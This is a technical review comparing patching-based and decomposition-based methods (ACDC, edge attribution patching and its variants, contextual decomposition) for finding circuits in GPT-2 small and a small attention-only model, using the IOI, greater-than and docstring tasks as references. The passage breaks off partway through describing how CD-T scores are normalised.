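# Decomposition and patching methods for finding circuits in language models: how far they agree and what they cost

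## Circuits, patching and the three tasks used for comparison

A circuit is the small part of a neural network that carries out one particular behaviour, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks in terms of their internal parts. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) dates the study of whole circuits to 2022; earlier work mostly looked at single features or neurons.

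Researchers traced the early circuits by hand, over many rounds of experiments. Two families of methods now automate this work. Patching-based methods replace pieces of the network's internal state and record how the output changes. Decomposition-based methods split the output of an unmodified run into contributions from each piece. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that its decomposition method takes seconds where ACDC, a well-known patching method, often takes hours, and that it recovers the hand-found circuits better. Judging such a claim requires some knowledge of the parts of a language model, of patching, and of the three hand-found circuits used as the reference for comparison.

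### The model as a graph

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Most of the evidence on circuit-finding methods comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

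At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a numerical code for the token and its position. Every head and every MLP reads the stream and adds its output back in. After the last layer, the stream is therefore the sum of the starting code and the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The model rescales this sum and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits.

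Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one. This gives each of those positions a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the positions' values. When a position gets a large weight, researchers say the head attends to it. An MLP processes each position separately.

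The model can therefore be drawn as a graph. A node is a component such as a head or an MLP. An edge carries one node's output to another node's input, and each node's input is the sum of what its incoming edges carry. A circuit is a subgraph made up of the nodes and edges responsible for one behaviour. To run a circuit on its own, researchers keep its nodes as they are and knock out everything else.

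Papers define the graph's nodes at different levels of detail, which matters when comparing their circuits. Some treat an attention head as one node, while others treat the same head at two token positions as two nodes, so a "26-head circuit" can be a large or a tiny fraction of the model depending on how nodes are counted. Hsu and colleagues select nodes but do not score edges.

### Patching one prompt

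In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the sensible next token is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and measured success mainly by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name roughly 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The logit difference is useful because it cancels whatever raises both names' logits equally, such as the model's general expectation that some name comes next.

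GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of these prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a recent study that still uses IOI, reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the model. The gap is probably because accuracy requires the right name to have the highest logit in the whole vocabulary, while the logit difference compares it with only one other name.

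Activation patching needs a second, corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues keep the sentence frame and put in three unrelated names, something like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Now no name is repeated and no answer stands out. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and note the logit difference.
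3. Run the clean prompt again, but at one chosen component overwrite the output with the saved one. Let everything downstream recompute, and note the logit difference again.

If the logit difference falls a lot, the component carried information that the model needed to pick Mary. Patching can also reverse the model's preference. When Wang and colleagues patched four heads with their outputs on sentences where the two names had swapped roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred John about as strongly as it had preferred Mary.

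One can also patch from the clean run into the corrupted one, which does not always find the same components. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) explain why in the discussion under their post, *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. Suppose the answer comes out right only if two heads both work. Breaking either head in a clean run ruins the answer, but restoring just one in a corrupted run changes nothing, so only patching into the clean run finds them. If either head alone is enough, only patching into the corrupted run finds them. They advise checking both directions.

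Ordinary patching also combines two kinds of influence, because a patched head changes the logits directly and changes every later head that takes its output as input. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates them. It changes the head's output only along chosen paths, such as the one straight to the logits, and holds the other heads at their clean values while computing the signal that reaches the end of each path.

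Ablation is the wider term for removing a component's specific information, and it has three common forms. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the average output as a constant offset, and zero is far from that average. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, which is the same as patching when that input is the corrupted prompt.

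The choice of reference set matters as much as the formula. Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name sentences, separately for each template. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI prompts, the mean would still have contained the information that one name occurs twice, which is most of what the task requires. Their choice also keeps what IOI prompts share with the three-name sentences, such as grammar. So the circuit they found explains which name the model picks, but little about how the model predicts that a name comes next.

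### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They path-patched each head's direct route to the logits and found three whose removal cut the logit difference sharply and two whose removal raised it. Next they looked for heads that feed the queries of the three helpful ones, then for heads that feed those, and so on back towards the input. At each stage they also examined attention patterns and ran small tests of what a head does. The three helpful heads, for example, copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

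The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and covers 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. The usual notation gives layer and head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after the first "John" | copies information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and marks the name as repeated |
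| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | marks the repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | writes against the name it attends to |
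| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | last token | mostly idle; after a knockout of the name movers, these heads make up for the loss |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the sentence, John. S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues closely approximated the logit difference as 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each term is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, so position counts more than twice as much. They speculate that the negative name movers may lower the model's training loss by hedging against confident mistakes.

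The 26-head circuit is an imperfect answer key, because a smaller circuit matches the full model's score more closely. With the rest of the heads mean-ablated, the 26 heads keep 87% of the model's logit difference (the share that later work calls faithfulness, apart from differences in baseline), which is 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues also built a 13-head circuit for contrast, leaving out the backup and negative heads and the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads, and it comes within 0.1. Ten of the 13 omitted heads are backup and negative name movers, which the larger circuit includes because they matter under knockouts or push against the right name. A search for the smallest circuit with the right score would have no reason to include them. The other three (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) do help the model towards the right name, through the keys of the S-inhibition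 heads.

In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the effects. The effects were similar when they chose heads at random or removed whole classes. But when they searched greedily for the sets of heads that made the circuit and model differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the model must contain relevant components that the circuit lacks. They admit that their cutoff for a backup name mover, an effect above 2%, was arbitrary, though the exact choice barely changes the circuit's behaviour. They also left the MLPs out of the search. Removing any one MLP after the first layer does little harm, but removing all of them makes the model fail.

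The IOI circuit also reflects GPT-2 small more than the task. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of IOI, and a two-layer model with one head per layer did about as well as one with several heads.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the same model sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Because many answers are right, they replaced the logit difference with a probability difference, which is the total probability on years above the start year minus the total on the rest. GPT-2 small scores 81.7% on a scale from −100% to 100%.

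Their corrupted prompt changes the start year's last two digits to 01, so a component that reads them will favour every later year, including those between 01 and 32 that are wrong for the clean prompt. Path patching back from the logits identified MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1. Patching through those MLPs then added heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. The seven heads attend to the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence. MLPs 9, 10 and 11 compute the comparison, and MLP 8 contributes mostly through its effect on those three. With corrupted input everywhere outside this circuit, the model still scores 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original score. Swapping the inputs, so that only the circuit receives corrupted input, lowers the score to −36.6%.

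The greater-than circuit has two versions that start at different points. The main version begins at the seven heads. A fuller version in the appendix goes back to the input and adds MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but leaves out whatever shapes the seven heads' queries. Anyone who scores a method against the circuit has to choose one. (Two plot captions have heads 7.11 and 8.10, apparently in error for 7.10 and 8.11.) The circuit also depends on the prompt's wording. On a bare sequence of rising years, it recovers only 67.8% of performance, and Hanna and colleagues had to add MLP 7 and two more heads to reach 90.3%.

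Hsu and colleagues compare methods on attention heads alone, which leaves out more on this task than on the others. They score methods on finding the heads that fetch the year, but not on finding the MLPs that compare it.

### Docstring completion in a four-layer model

The third task uses a much smaller model, with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, trained on English text and Python code. A Python function often has a docstring, a note that describes its arguments one per line in the order they appear in the function's definition. If a function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, and the docstring has already covered load and size, the next name should be files. Heimersheim and Janiak chose the task because the four-layer model could do it and a similar three-layer model could not.

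The model gets the plain version of the task right about 75% of the time. Accuracy fell to 56% when extra arguments were added so that counting lines or excluding names already used would no longer give the answer. The logit difference is the logit of the correct argument name minus that of the highest-scoring wrong one, and it averages only 0.5.

They used three corrupted prompts, which randomised different names: the answer's name in the definition, the other names in the definition, or the names in the docstring. For each prompt, they patched the residual stream layer by layer to see where the information went, then patched single heads to see which ones moved it. Heads 1.4 and 2.0 carry the name `size` from its place in the definition to the position of `files`, which comes after it. Heads 0.2 and 1.4 together find `size` in the docstring and carry it to the last token, so head 1.4 does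 different jobs at two positions. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match the information about `size` at the `files` position and the last token, and copy `files` to the output.

Three supporting heads (0.4, 0.5 and 1.2) bring the circuit to eight heads, and it is the weakest of the three references. With only those eight heads running and resample ablation elsewhere, the model is right 42% of the time, against 56% for the full model and 17% for chance. Adding heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 raises this to 58%, above the full model, yet the official list omits them. The list does include heads 0.2 and 0.4, which the three main corruptions could not reveal because their output hardly depends on the argument names. A patching method that uses the same corrupted prompts would also miss these two heads and score lower as a result. The circuit's connections are specified less precisely than its heads. *Docstring official*,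 a documentation page for code that rebuilds the circuit, notes that Heimersheim and Janiak tested it by patching heads rather than specific edges, and that they left some token positions unstated, so the code has to include every position in a range.

### Change and contribution

Hsu and colleagues call circuits of this kind an "imperfect reference standard", and use them because nobody knows the true ones. All three circuits came from patching experiments combined with human judgement. When an automatic patching method ranks their heads highly (usually scored by ROC AUC), it partly repeats the procedure that produced the list. The same score is a more independent check on a decomposition method, but it still measures agreement with patching rather than whether the circuit is correct.

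Patching measures how much the output changes when a component changes, while decomposition measures how much of the output on an ordinary run came from that component. The two numbers would be equal in a purely linear network with the same baseline for both, but transformers are not linear, and later heads respond to what earlier heads have written. In the IOI circuit, the name movers make the largest direct contributions to the right name, yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up the loss. A method that adds up contributions should rank those heads near the top, while one that knocks them out together and reruns the model could rank them near the bottom. Both would be correct about what they measure, so a claim that the faster method finds the same circuit needs separate evidence.

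## How ACDC and edge attribution patching find a circuit

ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) both automate the kind of patching that Wang and colleagues did by hand. ACDC (Automated Circuit DisCovery) patches the edges of the model's graph one at a time and deletes those that barely affect the output. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, so it can score all the edges at once.

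*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ACDC, breaks circuit research into three steps. The researcher picks a behaviour and a way to measure it, decides how finely to divide the model, and then patches repeatedly until only the relevant parts remain. ACDC and edge attribution patching automate the third step. The researcher still makes the choices in the first two, and these have a large effect on the resulting circuit.

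### What the researcher has to choose

Both methods need pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, because the methods match activations position by position. For the IOI task, Conmy and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences as the corrupted prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, change only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". Nanda, in the 2023 post *Attribution Patching*, makes Mary the giver, so that "John" becomes the right answer. Both of Nanda's sentences repeat a name, so patching between them misses any component that only detects this kind of sentence.

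The methods also need a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. The logit difference can be used, but Conmy and colleagues prefer the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. If the model gives next token *i* probability *p*ᵢ and the circuit gives it *q*ᵢ, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It works for any next-token task because it doesn't require specifying which answers are right.

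The remaining choice is how finely to divide the model into edges. A search over edges usually treats a head's query, key and value as three separate inputs, each of which can receive the output of every component in an earlier layer. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 such edges in GPT-2 small, while Conmy and colleagues count 32,923. The difference of 432 is exactly three per head, so it probably comes from an extra link for each head's query, key and value. Merging the three inputs would leave 11,611 edges. Conmy and colleagues merged them for their best-known IOI run, which made it faster.

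### ACDC step by step

ACDC starts with the whole model and prunes it:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every component's output.
2. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input, and begin at the output.
3. Pick one edge that enters the current node. Replace what it carries with the saved corrupted value, and run the model on the clean prompts. The sending component still passes its ordinary output along its other edges.
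4. Measure the KL divergence from the full model. If it has grown by less than a threshold, written τ, delete the edge, which means that it carries the corrupted value for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

With G for the full model, H for the circuit so far and H′ for the circuit without the edge under test, ACDC deletes the edge if

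KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ.

ACDC avoids keeping useless parts by working backwards. Once it has deleted every edge out of a head, nothing the head computes can reach the output, so the edges into the head make no difference and ACDC deletes them too.

Each test compares two pruned circuits, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues usually work from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones within a layer. In a two-layer model that continues repeated text, they got better results by reversing the order of heads within each layer.

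They also built a toy model in which either of two heads is enough for the right output. ACDC deletes whichever head it tests first, because the other is still enough. The second head is now essential, so ACDC keeps it and returns a circuit that works but is missing the first head. ACDC could easily leave out GPT-2 small's backup name movers in the same way.

ACDC is slow because it needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. It tests each edge once, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) overstates this growth by calling it exponential.

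### What the threshold does to the circuit

A higher threshold lets ACDC delete more edges. These are some of the runs that Conmy and colleagues report:

| Task | Metric | Threshold τ | Edges kept | Edges in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.005 | 258 | 1,377 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.095 | 34 | 1,377 |
| Docstring | logit difference | 0.067 | 98 | 1,377 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.00398 | 443 | 32,923 |
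| Greater-than | probability difference | 0.01585 | 68 | about 32,000 |

The threshold is in the same units as the metric, so a value that suits one metric means little for another.

In the docstring task, the 258-edge KL circuit has a KL divergence of 0.33 from the full model and an average logit difference of 0.58, against the model's 0.48. The 34-edge KL circuit does much worse, with a divergence of 1.2 and a logit difference of −1.7, so on average it gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. The 37 connections that Conmy and colleagues reconstructed from the hand-found circuit do about as badly, with a logit difference of −1.6. The 34-edge circuit's divergence is more than twelve times the threshold τ because τ limits only the increase from each deletion, and the increases add up.

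For IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 leaves nine heads, all in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found. These make up about a third of that circuit. Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 adds the negative name movers, along with heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that are not in the hand-found circuit. For greater-than, the 68 edges ACDC found are about a quarter of the 262 in Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-found circuit. Conmy and colleagues' results are more modest than the claim in a recent review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits for both tasks.

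The metric also affects which heads ACDC keeps. Removing a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so ACDC deletes these heads at any threshold when it is set to keep the logit difference high. In one early run of this kind, the circuit's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, sometimes below the full model's and sometimes above it. KL divergence penalizes a change in either direction, so ACDC can find the negative heads with this metric, though only at very low thresholds.

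### EAP as a straight-line estimate

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids a separate run for each edge by assuming that the metric changes linearly with the activations. Nanda introduced attribution patching, and Syed and colleagues adapted it to find circuits.

Let *e* be the list of numbers that an edge carries, and let L(*e*) be the metric on the clean prompt when the edge carries *e*. Patching the edge changes *e* from its clean value to its corrupted value. A first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope at the clean value in a straight line, gives

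L(*e*_corrupted) ≈ L(*e*_clean) + (*e*_corrupted − *e*_clean) · ∂L/∂*e*.

The gradient ∂L/∂*e* lists how fast the metric changes with each number in *e*. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The last term therefore estimates how much patching would change the metric.

The edge carries the sender's output, which is one term in the sum that the receiver takes as its input. Adding a small amount to that term has the same effect as adding it to the whole sum. The gradient for the edge is therefore the gradient for the receiver's input, and the score becomes

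score = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · (gradient at the receiver's input).

Here is one edge with invented numbers. The real lists have 768 entries in GPT-2 small, but three are enough to show the calculation:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's clean output | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Sender's corrupted output | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Change | −0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
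| Gradient at the receiver | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product | −1.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The products add up to −1.0, so EAP estimates that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.0, for example from 3.5 to 2.5. The second entry contributes nothing because the sender's output there is the same on both prompts.

Suppose the same sender also feeds another receiver, whose gradient is (0.1, 3.0, 0.2). The change in the sender's output is the same as before, so without running the model again we get a score of −0.06 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.04, and this edge hardly matters.

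This reuse is why three passes are enough to score every edge. Two forward passes, one on the corrupted prompt and one on the clean prompt, give every sender's output on each. A backward pass from the metric on the clean prompt gives the gradient at every receiver, since backpropagation (the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network) calculates these along the way. GPT-2 small has 157 possible senders (the input, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 receiving inputs. Each of the 32,491 edge scores combines a sender's change in output between the two prompts with a receiver's gradient.

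Conmy and colleagues had already used nearly the same formula as EAP when they compared ACDC with an adapted version of HISP, a 2019 method for deciding which heads to prune. Their version applies the formula to whole components, while EAP applies it to the connections between them.

### Choosing edges from the scores

Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top *k*. Because the ranking ignores sign, edges from the negative name movers can be kept as easily as edges from the helpful ones. The user still has to choose *k*, just as an ACDC user has to choose τ. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a language model with a different architecture, uses a binary search to find the smallest number of edges that reaches a target score.

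The top *k* edges may not connect. A chosen edge can lead into a head that has no chosen edge out of it, so it has no effect on the output. Hanna and colleagues avoid this with a greedy search. They start with only the output node, then repeatedly add the edge with the highest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit, along with the node it comes from. Every node therefore has a route to the output, though it may still lack one from the input. They prune such nodes afterwards. In a task where GPT-2 small has to match a verb to its subject, EAP missed a crucial edge from the input to the first MLP, and pruning then removed everything from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.

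EAP can also prune edges before ACDC runs. Syed and colleagues ran EAP on the docstring task, then ran ACDC on the remaining edges, and recovered the circuit found by hand better than with EAP alone. They recommend this order for future work.

### Where the estimate breaks down

EAP estimates the effect of patching an edge from the metric's slope at one point, so the estimate is poor if the metric is flat there but changes further along. KL divergence is the extreme case. On the clean prompt with nothing patched, the circuit and the model are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero. EAP would then give every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore use each task's own metric, such as the logit difference, instead of KL divergence, which Conmy and colleagues recommend.

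Flat spots also occur with other metrics. If a head's attention weight on a token is already close to one, a small change to its query hardly moves the weight, while a large change could shift its attention to another token. The same problem occurs in the toy model with two interchangeable heads, where a small change in either head makes no difference while both are working. In Conmy and colleagues' test, the HISP score found neither head.

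The estimate can also be too large. Syed and colleagues examined an edge in the docstring task whose corruption raises the logit difference slightly. When they moved the edge gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, the logit difference curve bent downwards, so the slope at the start greatly overestimated the rise. The outliers they examined carry token and position embeddings, and they suspect that a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model. On the docstring task, EAP's scores match the exact patching scores only loosely.

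Nanda found a similar pattern on IOI. Attribution patching worked well for the outputs of single heads, but badly for the first MLP and the whole residual stream. Part of the reason is that the model rescales the stream before each component reads it. If a patch only made the stream longer or shorter, the rescaling would cancel the change, so the gradient along the stream's direction is zero. This matters much less for a single head's output, which is a small part of the stream.

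### Averaging gradients with EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues' answer is EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, a 2017 technique for working out which parts of an input matter. EAP-IG takes the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, and averages them. Since nobody can run a model on a sentence that is 40% "John" and 60% "Sally", it blends the numerical codes of the tokens instead. With *m* steps, step *k* uses the input

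corrupted + (*k*/*m*) × (clean − corrupted), for *k* = 1, 2, …, *m*.

The score is still the change in the sender's output times the gradient at the receiver, but the gradient is now averaged over the *m* steps. With *m* = 1, the only step is the clean input, so the method is the same as EAP.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the logit difference follows 3.5 − 2λ³ as an edge goes from clean (λ = 0) to corrupted (λ = 1). Patching the edge lowers the logit difference by 2. The slope is −6λ², which is zero at the clean end, so EAP scores the edge at zero. With five steps, the slopes are −3.84, −2.16, −0.96, −0.24 and 0, and their average is −1.44. With fifty steps, the average is −1.94, which is close to the true change of −2.

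The example changes only one edge, while EAP-IG blends the whole input, so every component's activations shift together. Its average gradient therefore may not give the exact effect of patching one edge, however many steps it uses. A variant by Marks and colleagues (2024) blends the activations themselves, but it needs separate passes for each layer, and Hanna and colleagues found that it worked about as well as EAP-IG.

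EAP-IG can use KL divergence because the model's predictions on a blended input differ from those on the clean input, so the gradient is no longer zero. Only the last step, which uses the clean input, adds nothing to the score.

Hanna and colleagues use five steps for EAP-IG, so it runs five forward and five backward passes over the data, while EAP runs one of each. Both methods also need a forward pass on the corrupted prompts. Three steps did about as well on the three tasks where they tested this, but two steps gave poor circuits on greater-than. Integrated gradients usually takes 20 to 300 steps. Hanna and colleagues suggest that so few are enough here because the clean and corrupted prompts are much closer together than the usual pair of inputs, such as a photograph and a black image, or because finding a circuit may not require accurate scores.

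A simpler method averages just two gradients, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks. Most of the improvement over EAP therefore seems to come from including a gradient far from the clean prompt, and less from averaging along the path between the prompts.

### Position-aware EAP

Standard EAP adds up an edge's scores over all token positions, and Conmy and colleagues' docstring runs also merge positions, so neither can show that head 1.4 does different jobs at two positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, note that an edge with a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero. On IOI in GPT-2 small, such cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% from using a different sample of prompts. Their method, PEAP, scores each edge separately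 at each position. It also scores the links inside a head from one position to another. To do this, it swaps a single query, key or value, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. When prompts differ in length, a language model labels the matching stretches of text, such as the subject or the start year, and PEAP adds up the scores within each stretch. On greater-than, its circuits were as faithful as standard EAP's with orders of magnitude fewer edges, partly because a circuit that ignores position has to include each of its edges at every position.

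## How contextual decomposition, information flow routes and relevance patching find a circuit

ACDC and EAP score a connection by how much the output would change if the connection carried something else. Decomposition methods start from an ordinary run of the model and divide each component's activation into parts that come from different sources. Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) follows one attention head's contribution forward through the network. Information flow routes (IFR) start at the prediction and work backwards, keeping the vectors that make up most of the model's internal state at each step. Relevance patching (RelP) combines the two approaches by taking the difference in activations between two prompts, as patching does, and multiplying it by a coefficient from a decomposition method.

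### How CD-T splits an activation

Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced contextual decomposition in 2018 to measure how much a word or phrase contributes to the output of an LSTM, an older type of language network. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, extended it to transformers, as CD-T, and to contributions from components inside the network. The paper's first version used BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once, and compared CD-T with path patching. By its last revision, in March 2025, Hsu and colleagues had changed how CD-T handles attention and added the comparison with ACDC and EAP.

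The user first picks a source, such as the output of head 7.9. CD-T then writes every later activation *x* as a sum, *x* = β + γ, where the relevant part, β, is the share that CD-T attributes to the source and the irrelevant part, γ, is the rest. Each type of layer has a rule for computing the β and γ of its output from those of its input. In general, the rule expands the output in terms of the input's β and γ, puts the terms that depend only on β into the new β, and puts the rest into the new γ.

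A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant, the bias *b*. The products Wβ and Wγ are easy to assign, but the bias comes from neither part. CD-T shares it out in proportion to their sizes:

β_out = Wβ + *b* × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ_out = Wγ + *b* × |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

Suppose that, for one number in the output, Wβ is 3, Wγ is 1 and the bias is 2. The relevant part gets three quarters of the bias and becomes 4.5, and the irrelevant part gets one quarter and becomes 1.5. They add up to 6, the layer's real output, and their ratio is still three to one, which the rule is meant to preserve. The rule uses absolute values, so an irrelevant part of −1 would also get a quarter of the bias and become −0.5.

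Activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside an MLP, need a different rule because their output for a sum is not the sum of their outputs. The first version of the paper gives the rule for ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

β_out = ½ [ReLU(β) + ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(γ)]

This averages the output when β is the only input and the increase in output when β is added to γ. With β = 3 and γ = −1, these are 3 and 2, so the relevant part of the output is 2.5. Swapping the roles of β and γ gives −0.5 for the irrelevant part, and the two parts sum to the full output, ReLU(2) = 2. Removing β from the model's actual input would lower the output by 2, not 2.5, so even for a single ReLU, the CD-T contribution can differ from the effect of an ablation.

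### What CD-T does with attention

A head computes its queries, keys and values with linear layers, so CD-T can split each of them with the linear rule. The difficulty comes when the head multiplies a query by a key to get an attention score. Hsu and colleagues count only the product of the two relevant parts as relevant:

β_score = β_key · β_query / √*d*

where *d* is the length of the key. The irrelevant part is the full score minus β_score. CD-T then applies softmax to the relevant scores alone to get relevant attention weights, and multiplies these by the relevant values to get the relevant output. At each stage, the irrelevant part is again whatever remains of the real total.

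Suppose that the key is 2 + 1 and the query is 3 + 1, with the relevant part first in each sum, and leave out the division by √*d*. The full score is 3 × 4 = 12. CD-T assigns 2 × 3 = 6 to the relevant part and the other 6 to the irrelevant part. Removing the source's contribution from both the key and the query would leave a score of 1 × 1 = 1, a drop of 11. The extra 5 comes from the mixed terms, 2 × 1 and 1 × 3, which depend on the source but which CD-T assigns to the irrelevant part.

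Applying softmax to the relevant scores can make a head appear to move much less from the source than it does. Suppose a head can see ten tokens and puts 90% of its attention on one of them, the only token where the source has written. The head's query, at a later token, has no relevant part, so all ten relevant scores are zero and softmax gives each token a weight of 0.1. If the relevant value at the source's token is 2, the relevant output is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The head really moves 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from the source, and the remaining 1.6 goes into γ. The first version of CD-T would give 1.8, because it left the attention weights whole and split only the values.

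When the attention weights are left whole, a source gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work this way, by changing the queries of the name movers. The later equations do not solve this problem. The keys at "Mary" and "John" contain nothing from an S-inhibition head's output at the last token, so the relevant part of those scores is zero and the shift in attention counts as irrelevant. Under the published equations, the only relevant part of a name mover's output is whatever it copies from the last token itself.

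Hsu and colleagues nevertheless found three of the four S-inhibition heads among the most relevant sources when they used the name movers as targets. The ranking may reflect the small amount that name movers copy from the last token. If so, CD-T can find the right heads even when it doesn't show why they matter.

### From relevant parts to a ranking of heads

CD-T needs an initial split of each source head's output. Hsu and colleagues set γ to the head's mean output over a reference set, the same baseline as in mean ablation, and β to the deviation from that mean.

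The reference set differs from task to task. For IOI it is Wang and colleagues' set of sentences with three unrelated names. For greater-than it is 100 sentences that the model cannot sensibly complete, and for docstring it is prompts with random argument names in both the definition and the docstring. The paper describes CD-T as needing no manually crafted examples. It does not need a matching corrupted prompt for every clean one, but people chose what to vary in all three reference sets, and that choice affects which heads count as relevant, as it does in ablation.

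How a source is scored depends on the target. In the first round the target is the model's output, and the score is usually the task metric applied to the relevant part of that output. Suppose the logit for "Mary" is 15, of which 2 is relevant, and the logit for "John" is 11.5, of which 0.5 is relevant. The source then accounts for 1.5 of the 3.5 logit difference.

In later rounds the targets are heads, and the task metric no longer applies to them. The score for source *s* and targets T is a ratio of sizes, added up over the targets:

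R(*s*, T) = sum over *t* in T of ‖β_t‖₁ / ‖γ_t‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the relevant part of a target's activation is (0.6, −0.2) and the irrelevant part is (3, 1), the score is 0.8/4 = 0.2. The first version averaged the absolute values of β without dividing by anything, so targets with large activations counted for more.

The ratio has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a source pushes a target towards the right answer or away from it. Hsu and colleagues treat this partly as a strength, because it lets CD-T find heads that work against the task, such as the negative name movers in IOI. They also list it as a limitation, since someone reading the circuit may want to know the direction.

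The scores need two further adjustments, which the paper describes as heuristics:

- **Normalising by layer.** Scores for sources in different layers can have very different typical sizes, because the numbers grow or shrink as they pass through the network. Hsu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the average size of the scores in the same layer. If the heads in one layer score 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08, and those in another score 1, 1 and 4, the top head in each gets a normalised score of 2. The result shows how far a head stands out from its layer, so a head can rank highly in a layer that contributes very little overall.
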